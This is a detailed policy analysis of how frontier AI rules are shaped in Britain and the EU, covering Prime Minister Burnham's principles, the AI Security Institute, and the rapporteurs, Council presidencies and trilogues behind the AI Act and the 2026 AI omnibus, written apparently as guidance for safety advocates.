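- AI for good: governments and developers try to get the most benefit from AI while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to these principles through the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact". AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. AISI will also offer expertise to other countries and independent evaluations to AI companies.

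Little of this would be binding. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. His office promised one new amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would commit the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover its own services. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

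### Where the principles came from

Byrne told Burnham that the principles "echo a lot of the principles" in his committee's report. That evening, in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) went further, writing that the prime minister had "picked up" many of the committee's principles. Burnham had given a different explanation at the hearing, saying that his intervention came from AISI, conversations with the leading labs, including Anthropic, and talks with other leaders.

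Burnham's principles include incident reporting and independent verification, both of which the committee had asked for 12 days earlier. But Burnham was already committed to something of this kind. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) traces the institute's work on standards to a speech he gave at the United Nations on 22 September, three weeks before Byrne's hearing and eight weeks before the report. In that speech he promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and "with appropriate transparency".

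Burnham also left out the committee's more demanding ideas. His principles don't mention a legal right of access to models, a power to halt deployment, liability or whistleblowers. If he had been working from the report, he would probably have included some of these, at least in a weaker form.

The evidence fits Burnham's explanation better, though AISI's letter can't have started the process. It arrived the day before he spoke, too late to have produced a plan with a named international agreement and a new Cabinet committee. He told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" and had begun to notice a change in what people told him as he prepared for the G20. AISI had also been working on standards for weeks. Probably this earlier advice influenced him more, and the letter and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions gave him public reasons to act.

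Burnham had a reason to tell the story this way, because a prime minister looks better following expert advice than giving in to backbenchers. He may have read the committee's report without mentioning it, but nobody has produced evidence that it changed what he was going to say, and he had offered to make his announcement before Byrne asked about AI.

Advocates of binding regulation should worry more about the part the labs played than about the argument over credit. Burnham said that even people in the labs had become worried about the lack of guardrails. Their concern may well be sincere, but companies that help set the terms of a discussion can steer it towards commitments they are happy to make. Byrne raised a version of this problem when he asked whether the labs would go along with the principles, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside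 evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

### What expert officials can get, and what they can't

AISI's directors have several advantages over a backbencher. Their staff test models before the public can use them, so they know things that MPs can only learn from the institute or the companies. AISI has also been in the prime minister's part of government since he abolished the technology department in July. A written warning from the government's own experts is risky for him to ignore, because after a serious incident people would ask what he had known and when. An MP can give the same warning, but ministers receive many warnings, and an MP's usually wouldn't rest on government-funded tests.

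Advocates can try to use this channel without meeting a minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits have adopted AISI's evaluation tools, so researchers at those groups can produce results that the institute can readily check. This favours groups with technical staff over those that rely on volunteers or protests.

But officials work for the government they advise. Burnham chose to publish AISI's letter but could have kept it private. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act gives a panel of independent scientists the right to send formal alerts to the AI Office.

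AISI also has a reason to avoid asking for compulsory rules. It relies on the companies' goodwill for access to their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this access has been under threat. In its October paper, AISI stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. If its directors campaigned for a law the companies disliked, AISI might lose access to new models long before Parliament passed anything. The officials with the most influence over the prime minister are therefore poorly placed to argue for binding regulation.

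Other officials have more freedom to speak, but ministers don't have to agree with them. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before selling them. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted independent evaluation to become an established requirement, and compared it with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted global spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's annual funding of £80 million.

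The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went on the BBC and rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it could lose access to foreign technology, including the systems it needs to defend itself against other people's AI. His position is consistent with Burnham's principles, since Burnham never said independent checks should be compulsory. But it shows that six days after the prime minister's warning, the government still preferred an international agreement to a British testing law.

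Reynolds's argument depends on how companies would respond. They already let AISI test many of their models, so a duty to keep doing so might add little burden. If they would sooner withhold a model from Britain than accept that duty, the voluntary arrangement is less secure than ministers suggest. Companies could also object to release delays or penalties for failing a test, but a bill could limit both. Byrne's committee scrutinises Reynolds's department, so it is well placed to question him about this. The government's reply to the committee's report is due in January 2027.

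## Rapporteurs and amendments in the European Parliament

In April 2023 about a dozen members of the European Parliament (MEPs) spent 11 days agreeing on legal duties for the developers of models like the one behind ChatGPT. They made up less than 2% of the Parliament, and ten times as many politicians later backed ControlAI's campaign statement in Britain. But the MEPs were negotiating a text that was already heading for a vote, and in June Parliament adopted most of what they had agreed.

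### From committee to mandate

When the Commission proposes a law, Parliament first decides which committee will handle it. Committees often compete for important proposals, and they took more than seven months to settle who would get the AI Act. In December 2021 it went jointly to the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees, while Legal Affairs, Industry and Culture got a formal say over some of its articles. Outside groups can't add wording at this stage, but the choice of committee affects which arguments will work later, because members who mostly deal with product rules tend to ask different questions from those who deal with policing and privacy.

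Each political group has a coordinator on every committee. According to L24, a Lithuanian news site, the coordinators together prepare the choice of rapporteurs. Groups usually bid points for the reports they want most, and larger groups have more points. The rapporteurs for the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The shadow rapporteurs included Axel Voss, who later became rapporteur for the liability directive.

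The rapporteur then writes a draft report with proposed changes to the Commission's text. This is the best chance for an outside group with a well-written clause, because the rapporteur can include the clause without anyone else's agreement, and it becomes a starting point for the negotiations. Co-rapporteurs have to agree with each other first. Other committees may also adopt opinions, so advocates can take their clause to those committees if the rapporteur isn't interested.

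After the draft report, any MEP can propose amendments before a set deadline. For the AI Act the deadline was 1 June 2022, and members of the two lead committees proposed more than 3,300 amendments, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 491 under Voss's name alone. An advocate with one friendly member can therefore get almost any wording proposed as an amendment, but this achieves little by itself.

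Most of these amendments disappear when the rapporteurs and shadows meet in private to combine rival versions into compromise amendments. If the committee adopts a compromise, the amendments it replaces fall without a separate vote. New wording can still be added at this stage, but only through someone at the meetings or their staff. A group that has its clause in an amendment still needs a rapporteur or shadow to defend it.

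The committee votes next and sends its report to the plenary. Only the committee, a political group or at least a twentieth of all members can propose amendments in plenary, so advocates mostly try to protect or defeat existing wording. The text the plenary adopts is Parliament's mandate for negotiating with the national governments. According to Parltrack, at least the shadow rapporteurs join the rapporteur in those talks, so the same few people shape the text from the first draft to the end.

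### Duties the Commission left out

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. A system for choosing between job applicants was high-risk, so the company selling it had strict duties, while the developer of a general-purpose model, which had no single intended use, had almost no duties. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act*, published that August, asked for the law to cover future risks as well as existing ones, and used the language model GPT-3 as an example.

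National governments took up general-purpose AI before Parliament did. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a new Article 52a on general-purpose systems. The article mostly protected developers. Putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself have brought it under the law. The duties would have fallen on a company that used the system for a regulated purpose. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, still welcomed the article as the first time that regulating general AI was "on the table".

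After taking over the presidency, France replaced the article in May 2022. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) would have required developers whose general-purpose systems might have high-risk uses to manage risks, keep technical documentation and help the companies that built on their systems. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, and any developer that had in good faith ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions.

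Benifei and Tudorache's draft report, from the same spring, had no amendments on general-purpose AI, according to Open Future, a digital policy think tank. Tudorache told the committees on 11 May that developers of such systems "need not worry" about a regulatory burden, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. The remark is hard to interpret because he had just said he disagreed with attempts to exclude some types of AI from the law.

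The Legal Affairs Committee went further in September 2022, when it adopted Voss's opinion by 17 votes to one. The opinion gave the original developers of general-purpose systems a limited set of duties. Its definition of these systems matches the French presidency's almost word for word, so Voss or his staff very probably took it from the Council text (European Parliament, 2022).

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. Governments had been working on the position's section on general-purpose AI for months, so ChatGPT's release can't be why the Council included the subject. The Council did, however, leave much of the detail to a later implementing act.

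ChatGPT's effect on Parliament is easier to see. As late as February 2023, Tudorache said generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to Coulter and Mukherjee in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, he and Benifei were reported to be proposing detailed duties for general-purpose AI. According to Meyer (2023) in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI*, these included external audits of a model's performance, predictability and safety, and a duty to document risks that the developer couldn't reduce. Advocates' papers had been available for a year or more by then, so ChatGPT's sudden popularity explains the timing much better.

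The members settled the details in April. On the 17th the two rapporteurs proposed that developers disclose the copyrighted material they had used for training. Voss wanted developers to ask the owners' permission first, but the others rejected this as too restrictive. The final compromise did not class the models as high-risk, and the German liberal Svenja Hahn called it "innovation-friendly" for that reason. Tudorache told Reuters he was surprised by how easily they had agreed.

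The committees adopted their report on 11 May, with 771 amendments, and the plenary approved Parliament's position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The position set separate duties for developers of foundation models, defined as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts, test their models throughout development and register them in an EU database. An AI Office would have monitored them, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The law firm Fieldfisher thought GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if these rules had been in force. The duties in the final law differ because Parliament still had to negotiate with national governments.

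### Whose words were they?

Advocates had asked for much of what Parliament adopted, but this doesn't show they caused it. The best public evidence of what they wanted is the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022), which includes articles a member could have copied into an amendment. The table compares the paper with the French text of the same month and with Parliament's position a year later.

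| | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | French presidency, May 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | All developers of general-purpose systems | Developers whose systems might have high-risk uses, with exemptions | All developers of foundation models |
| Check before release | Assessment by an outside body | Self-assessment | Developer's own assessment, with independent experts |
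| Risks | Assess foreseeable misuse and look regularly for new risks | Manage risks and act on signs of misuse | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks |
| Companies building on the model | Instructions and safety information | Information they need to comply | Documentation and instructions |

Parliament's position was closer than the French text to the institute's paper on who should have duties. But neither Parliament's position nor the French text required an outside body to approve models before release, which was the institute's most demanding request. The remaining ideas appear in all three texts, so by 2022 they were probably common in Brussels.

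The definitions also show why matching wording is weak evidence. The institute and the French presidency listed almost the same functions for general-purpose systems, from image recognition to translation. The institute's paper mentions that France was considering moving the article, so the institute's staff knew something of the presidency's plans but had apparently not seen the finished text. The French text updated an explanatory passage from the Slovenian draft, and the institute and the presidency may both have taken the list from that draft.

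The institute wanted to cover systems "able to" perform these functions, while France's wording covered systems "intended" to perform them, which would have let developers influence whether the law applied by how they described their products. Parliament's definition of a foundation model avoided this problem, but it closely followed a definition that Stanford researchers had published in 2021. The institute's paper used similar wording and cited the Stanford work, so the members could have found it in either place, or in many others.

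The institute's open letter of March 2023 had a more visible effect. Members involved in the AI Act replied on 17 April with their own letter, which agreed with parts of the institute's and called for a world summit on very powerful AI (Tudorache, Benifei and Voss, 2023). But news of the rapporteurs' proposals on general-purpose AI had come out eight days before the institute published its letter. The amendment the rapporteurs proposed on 17 April was about copyright, which the institute's letter had not mentioned.

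Other groups were pressing for similar rules. In April a policy brief by the AI Now Institute and others argued that the law should not exempt the original developers, and the Mozilla Foundation counted 57 people and organisations that had joined its authors. They came mostly from the part of the field that worries about bias and corporate power, so the demand did not come only from groups concerned with extinction. When the committees voted in May, Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) correctly observed that the text included safeguards that a broad coalition of civil society groups had wanted, but this doesn't show whether members would have added them without the groups' pressure.

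Companies' influence is equally hard to prove. In June 2023 TIME published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. Parliament's position did not treat such models as high-risk either, but Hahn and others wanted that outcome for their own reasons.

Advocates probably helped keep the subject under discussion and gave members usable wording before most of them were interested. Given the Council text and Voss's opinion, Parliament would probably have adopted some duties even without ChatGPT, but it would have been less likely to create separate, much stricter rules for foundation models.

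### What research says about rapporteurs and lobbyists

*Allocation of Codecision Reports in the Fifth European Parliament* (Bjørn Høyland, 2006) examines who served as rapporteur between 1999 and 2004 on laws that Parliament and the Council decide together. Members whose national party was in government served more often than similar members from opposition parties. Such a rapporteur may be useful to advocates because he or she probably knows better what at least one government in the Council will accept.

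*The Appointment of Rapporteurs in the European Parliament* (Antoine Yoshinaka, Gail McElroy and Shaun Bowler, 2010) compared members' voting records and backgrounds with the reports they received. Members with relevant expertise, and those close to the mainstream of their own group, were more likely to get reports. An enthusiast with unusual views on AI would therefore be less likely to become a rapporteur, even if willing to meet campaigners.

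For *War of Words* (2020), Victor Kristof, Matthias Grossglauser and Patrick Thiran collected about 450,000 edits that MEPs had proposed over ten years and built a statistical model to predict which ones would beat the original text and rival edits. In this line of research, an edit had a better chance if the rapporteur was among its authors. Some of that advantage may come from good judgment rather than power, because a sensible rapporteur avoids proposing edits that will lose.

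*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, 2015) used interviews with Commission officials to compare what interest groups wanted with what they got on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. Citizen groups did better than business on average, probably because the Commission was usually proposing more regulation and business was defending the existing rules. The AI Act of 2021 also proposed more regulation, but the finding is less encouraging for safety advocates working on the AI omnibus, where the Commission wanted to delay and simplify rules.

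A direct way to detect influence is to look for copied text. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared amendments to the EU's data protection law with lobbyists' papers, and found passages that members had copied from companies such as Amazon and eBay. Copying proves where the words came from, though the member may have agreed with them already. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Aswin Suresh and colleagues (2023) also looked for similar meaning, using software to match lobby groups' position papers with MEPs' speeches. They tested the matches against public records of meetings and MEPs' retweets of lobby groups. Their best method ranked a real link above a false one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to find patterns among hundreds of members, but not to prove that one group persuaded one rapporteur.

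### What the meeting records leave out

Rapporteurs, shadows and committee chairs have had to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists since 2019. After a corruption scandal, Parliament extended the duty to all MEPs in September 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament strengthens rules on integrity, transparency and accountability*. Parliament had adopted its position on the AI Act three months earlier, so the meeting records are incomplete for the period when general-purpose AI entered the text. Westminster has no such rule for backbenchers, so nobody can check ControlAI's count of its briefings against MPs' published records.

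The 2023 reform also introduced declarations of input, in which rapporteurs list the organisations whose suggestions they used. Sven Giegold (2016), then a German Green MEP, had already asked for something similar. He accepted that lobbyists sometimes draft amendments but wanted the public to know which ones.

Sergey Lagodinsky, who wrote the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion on the AI omnibus, named 15 organisations in his declaration, including OpenAI, Volkswagen, the Mozilla Foundation and a German consumer federation. The list, in the European Parliament committee report, includes no AI safety group. It also doesn't connect any organisation to a particular amendment, so a reader can't tell whether Lagodinsky took a whole clause from OpenAI or one minor correction. The declaration rule covers reports and opinions but not the thousands of amendments that other members propose.

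The EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbying organisations, fills some of the gaps. It lists each organisation's declared budget, its staff and the legislation it tracks, so anyone can see that a technology company spends far more than a small charity. But organisations write their own entries, and the register doesn't record what they asked for in a meeting. A phone call or a conversation at a conference may not appear in any of these records.

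### A new majority for each law

Even a well-connected rapporteur can only amend what the Commission has proposed. ChatGPT appeared while the AI Act was still in committee, so members could respond within months. If the law had been finished a year earlier, or never proposed, members could only have asked the Commission for a new proposal.

Rapporteurs can't count on every member of a friendly group, because national parties, which choose the candidates for the next election, sometimes want their MEPs to vote differently. But Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland, in *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (2007), analysed recorded votes from 1979 to 2004 and found that MEPs voted mostly with their group rather than with others from their country. Advocates therefore still need the shadow rapporteurs, who can usually deliver most of their groups' votes. In April 2023 opposition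 from the European People's Party was enough to remove a proposed ban on using AI to monitor private communications, according to Rocking Robots, a technology news site.

The June 2024 election strengthened that party's position. When the new Parliament met in July, the European People's Party and the three groups to its right held 375 of the 720 seats, enough for a majority without the liberals or the left. The equivalent groups had fallen well short in the previous Parliament. Tudorache had not stood for re-election, so advocacy groups that had spent years explaining AI to him and his staff had to start again with somebody else.

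By 2026 the two rapporteurs on the AI omnibus were Arba Kokalari of the European People's Party and the liberal Michael McNamara. Their draft report contained only what they could both agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. MLex's *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* found a clear split between right and left in the amendments that followed. The committees still approved the report by 101 votes to nine. In the plenary's final vote in June, 423 members voted in favour, 57 voted against and 174 abstained (Matheson 2026), compared with 49 abstentions on the AI Act in 2024.

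## Council presidencies, national governments and trilogues

Parliament's amendments become law only if the national governments accept them. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the legal duties on foundation models that Parliament had adopted in June. In 2026 Spain pressed for a ban that the Commission had not proposed, and the ban is now part of the AI Act. Most of the bargaining in both cases took place in meetings that advocates could not attend.

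### How a government reaches its position

A government first forms its position in its capital, where one ministry, often the one for the economy or digital affairs, leads on a proposal and consults the others. The ministries agree instructions for an attaché, an official who covers the subject at the country's mission to the EU in Brussels. Attachés from all 27 countries meet in a working party and go through the text article by article. Anything they can't settle goes to the ambassadors, who meet as the Committee of Permanent Representatives (Coreper). Ministers often vote only at the end, without a debate.

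The presidency collects objections, rewrites the draft as a "compromise text" and sends it round again, until it thinks a qualified majority will accept it. Coreper then approves a mandate, which is the position the presidency takes into talks with Parliament.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows one round of this process. On 18 February 2026 Cyprus, which then held the presidency, asked for written comments on its second compromise text for the AI omnibus. Governments had eight days to reply, and 21 did. Estonia was still working out its mandate and had to wait for its parliament to examine the proposal. Germany called its views preliminary, but referred to a position paper it had submitted on 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission published the omnibus.

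A group that waited for the Commission's proposal was therefore already late in lobbying the German government. The Council also restricts these papers to officials, so a group needs someone who will share or describe a draft within days, while attachés are still writing their comments.

An AI safety group lobbying the Council also needs contacts in several national capitals. Attachés in Brussels follow instructions from their ministries at home, so persuading an attaché achieves little if the ministry disagrees. One friendly government can propose a clause, but others have to support it. Industry federations have members in most EU countries who can call their own ministries, while an AI safety group with a handful of staff in Brussels has to choose which capitals matter most.

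### Inside a trilogue

Officials prepare for a trilogue with a four-column table. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's mandate, and the fourth is for the agreed text. Staff fill in the easy rows at technical meetings, and the politicians meet only a few times to settle the rest.

Negotiators can settle some differences by choosing a point between the two positions. Mondaq (2026) records that the Council wanted to give companies until 2 February 2027 to start marking AI-generated content, while Parliament preferred 2 November 2026. They agreed on 2 December 2026.

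Negotiators find it harder to split the difference on a ban or an exemption, so one side often gives way on one article in return for something in another. They usually treat nothing as agreed until everything is, so they may trade away a clause that looked safe days earlier to settle an unrelated one. A group that follows only its own article won't anticipate this.

Outsiders have few ways to follow trilogues. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament must in principle release the four-column tables on request, even during negotiations. But a request can take weeks, and negotiators often make the last trades overnight. Most groups rely on people in the talks and on leaks. Even *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the omnibus deal by the law firm Taylor Wessing, relied on leaked drafts to explain the scope of one of the deal's bans.

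### Three governments against binding rules

In late October 2023, negotiators on the AI Act seemed close to agreeing on light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. Then, in the second week of November, French, German and Italian officials told the working party that they opposed binding rules on these models. Parliament's staff broke off a meeting in protest.

On 18 November, Reuters reported on a joint paper in which the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no fines for breaking the code. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself, much as British ministers later argued for regulating at the point of use.

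France and Germany also had AI companies to protect. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded that spring, looked like Europe's best chance of competing with OpenAI, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising it. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced a funding round of about $500 million.

The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, but under the four-state rule they could not block the AI Act by themselves. If the other 24 had all voted for it, it would have passed with support from governments representing only 53% of the population.

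Spain, which held the presidency, could not rule out a fourth state joining the three governments. But a blocking minority can only stop a whole law, and the three wanted most of the AI Act, which Parliament would not accept without rules on foundation models.

### The campaign and the December deal

Amnesty International warned on 27 November that the three governments risked unravelling the negotiations. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, argued publicly for binding rules. ControlAI, which had not yet begun briefing British MPs, devoted one of its first campaigns to the proposed exemption. Opponents of the exemption argued that it would leave small companies responsible for flaws in models they had bought from much larger ones.

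The campaigners were also lucky with their timing. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and took him back within a week. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, told Reuters that the episode showed why Europe couldn't rely on voluntary agreements.

The Commission drafted a compromise, and Spain used it to seek a new mandate from the other governments. The compromise kept legal duties but applied the strictest only to models with systemic risk, and it introduced the code of practice. The code gave the three governments something like their codes of conduct, but backed by legal duties and fines.

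The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and ran through the night. By morning the negotiators had largely settled the rules on general-purpose models. They still disagreed about police use of live facial recognition in public places, which Parliament wanted to ban and governments wanted to allow in some cases. In the deal reached late on 8 December, Parliament got binding duties on general-purpose AI but accepted exceptions that let police use live facial recognition to find victims and suspects of serious crimes.

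Nobody published minutes, so it isn't possible to prove that one concession was made in exchange for the other. But both were in the same package, which gave AI safety groups much of what they wanted and disappointed campaigners against facial recognition.

The three governments got some of what they wanted. Parliament had wanted every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce risks, but the final law puts this duty only on developers of the most capable models. Developers of open models are also exempt from some of the paperwork.

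The scientists and campaigners probably mattered less than Parliament's refusal to give way and the European election due in June 2024, which left little time for another attempt. But they may have made it easier for MEPs to hold firm, since MEPs could point to experts who agreed with them.

French president Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal three days later, saying that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. France still had reservations in January, but its chance of blocking the law faded when Germany decided to support it. Without Germany, France and Italy had about 28% of the EU's population and would have needed at least two more states, with roughly 7% between them, to block it. All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as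 Europe's independent alternative to American companies.

### The AI omnibus under Cyprus

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus while Denmark held the presidency, but Cyprus took over on 1 January 2026 and led nearly all the negotiations.

| Date | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission publishes its proposal | |
| 13 March 2026 | Ambassadors approve the Council's mandate | |
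| 26 March | Parliament adopts its position | 569 for, 45 against, 23 abstentions |
| 28 April | Trilogue | No deal after about 12 hours |
| 7 May | Trilogue | Provisional deal |
| 13 May | Ambassadors approve the deal | |
| 2 June | Parliament's committees approve the deal | 93 for, 4 against, 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | Parliament's final vote | 423 for, 57 against, 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | Council adopts the law | |

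The case for delaying the high-risk rules rested on more than the late technical standards. Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, that governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the Cypriot draft, keeping the original date could significantly raise companies' costs. This was a fair point, because a company can't easily design a product to meet an unfinished standard. But the delay rewarded governments that had missed their own deadlines and made people affected by these systems wait longer for protection.

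The Commission had wanted a flexible start date, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help to choose job applicants or assess students;
- 2 August 2028 for AI that works as a safety component in products such as lifts, a year later than the original AI Act required.

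Companies can plan around fixed dates more easily, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early, as the Commission's plan would have allowed.

### How a Spanish request became law

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that the EU prohibits. After the Grok scandal, Spain proposed adding "nudifiers", systems that produce intimate images of someone without their consent. The table gives some of the February responses, taken from the same Council of the EU document.

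| Government | Comment on the ban |
|---|---|
| Spain | Keeps its proposal and calls it a "red line" |
| France | Offers its own wording and adds child sexual abuse material |
| Ireland | Supports a ban on both, if carefully drafted |
| Belgium | Supports the aim, but not if it delays the omnibus |
| Slovenia | Supports the aim, but warns against duplicating other laws |
| Finland | Opposes new prohibitions because they could delay the omnibus |

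Spain has about 11% of the EU's population and could not have blocked the omnibus alone, but calling the ban a red line was an effective warning to a presidency with little time. In early March Cyprus circulated a text with a ban on sexual deepfakes, and the ambassadors endorsed it on 13 March. MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026) reports that governments also agreed on a last-minute exception that would let police generate fake abuse material to infiltrate paedophile networks.

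Parliament put a similar ban in its own position two weeks later. The two sides agreed on the principle but were still arguing over the details in late April, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026).

Spain and France had proposed different tests. The French wording covered systems "designed" to produce such images, which might well have missed Grok, a general chatbot. Spain's wording also covered systems that produced them, whatever their purpose. The final law, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* summarises, was closer to Spain's approach. It prohibits companies from selling a system made to produce such images, and from putting a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

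The rule on safety measures is probably the most useful precedent in the omnibus for people who want frontier AI rules. It makes it illegal to release a system without reasonable safeguards against a particular harm, even if the developer didn't intend the harm. A similar rule could cover help with building biological weapons. But Spain was responding to a scandal that had real victims and that every minister had heard about. Advocates of a weapons rule would have to persuade governments to act before anything comparable had happened.

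### A rejected idea comes back

Germany's main request was that companies that met their own industry's safety laws should also count as meeting the AI Act's requirements where the two overlapped. In February it complained that Cyprus had not yet taken the request into account. Spain supported the request, provided that the industry rules were at least as detailed as the AI Act. Finland's comments mentioned a broader proposal from Orgalim, a federation of European technology manufacturers, to remove a list of product laws from the AI Act's direct scope.

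The Council's mandate left the subject out, but Parliament's position moved every product category on that list, from toys to medical devices, into the part of the AI Act that mostly leaves the rules to each industry's own laws. Parliament may have had its own reasons, but manufacturers could press for the change in both institutions, and the one that seemed more promising in February was the one that mattered in April.

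This issue, more than the delay, caused the 28 April trilogue to fail, according to Conventus Law (2026). Parliament wanted the change, and the Council and the Commission refused. Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, had warned that the change could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society groups shared that concern. McNamara still had to negotiate from the position that Parliament's majority had adopted, so he could not drop the change.

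Each side blamed the other for the failure. But both wanted the delay in place before the 2 August deadline, so neither could hold out for long. The negotiators reached a deal at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). The deal removed only machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. For other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where an industry's own law already has similar ones, according to White & Case.

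After that, the main decisions were over. The ambassadors authorised Cyprus to tell Parliament that the Council would accept the agreed text if Parliament passed it unchanged, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows that the ministers who adopted the law were meeting to discuss employment, social policy and health. Lobbying them that week would have come about seven weeks too late to affect the main decisions.

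### What civil society won and lost

Many civil society groups had opposed reopening the AI Act, and they lost that argument in November 2025. They also failed to prevent the delay or to keep machinery fully under the Act. The nudifier ban was their clearest gain. Most other products stayed within the Act's direct scope, and companies must start marking AI-generated content two months earlier than the Commission proposed.

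Another gain concerned the EU's public database of high-risk systems. A developer can decide that a system in a high-risk area, such as recruitment, is not itself high-risk. The AI Act required the developer to register the system anyway, but the Commission proposed dropping this duty. Germany objected that regulators would then have no clear picture of which systems were in use, and that registering took little effort compared with the assessment a developer still had to carry out. Parliament and the Council both restored the duty.

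Germany was therefore an ally of the groups that wanted stricter rules on registration, even though it was asking for looser rules on products. A group that had dismissed Germany because of its stance in 2023 or its position on machinery would have missed a useful ally. Advocates need to know each government's position on each article, which takes much more work than sorting countries into friends and opponents.

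Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the conservative ECR group abstained from the final vote in Parliament because it wanted more simplification. The Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the law, though they welcomed the nudifier ban.

One German request mattered more to frontier AI groups than the rest of the omnibus. Germany asked for a clarification that researchers who openly publish a general-purpose model are not placing it on the market, which could have exempted some open models from the AI Act's duties. The request was one short comment in a long table, and a group following only the headlines about high-risk systems would probably have missed it. The announcements of the final deal don't mention it.

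### What a presidency can and can't do

A presidency has most influence over the order of business, the pace and the wording, because it decides which proposals get meetings, how long governments have to comment and which objections to answer in the next draft. Cyprus moved quickly on the omnibus and finished two days before Ireland took over. Tech Policy Press' *Ireland targets AI Omnibus, child safety in EU presidency agenda* had expected Ireland to complete the last step.

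But a presidency can't propose a law or adopt one by itself. It needs a qualified majority for its negotiating mandate, and has to go back to the ambassadors before offering Parliament anything they haven't approved. Other governments also expect it to act as an honest broker and put its own interests aside for six months.

Ireland's presidency shows how much room this leaves. Besides the AI omnibus, the Commission had proposed a second omnibus on data and privacy law. One clause would let companies train AI on people's personal data without asking for consent, by relying on their own "legitimate interest". Governments removed that clause from the main text in June. In September the privacy group noyb published an Irish draft that put it back.

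The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) quotes a Corporate Europe Observatory campaigner as saying that the draft went even further than the Commission's proposal. More than 50 academics had already asked Ireland to step aside from digital laws during its presidency because so many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Barry Colfer, a researcher at a Dublin institute, replied that Ireland takes the honest broker role seriously and that its position reflects a wider division in the EU.

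Both sides have a point. Germany and other large countries informally supported the idea, so Ireland may have been trying to build a majority rather than help companies based in Dublin. Either way, a few officials revived a clause that governments had removed three months earlier, though they still needed other governments and Parliament to accept it. The Irish Council presidency's *Policy Programme* (2026) aimed for a deal with Parliament on the digital package by the end of the year.

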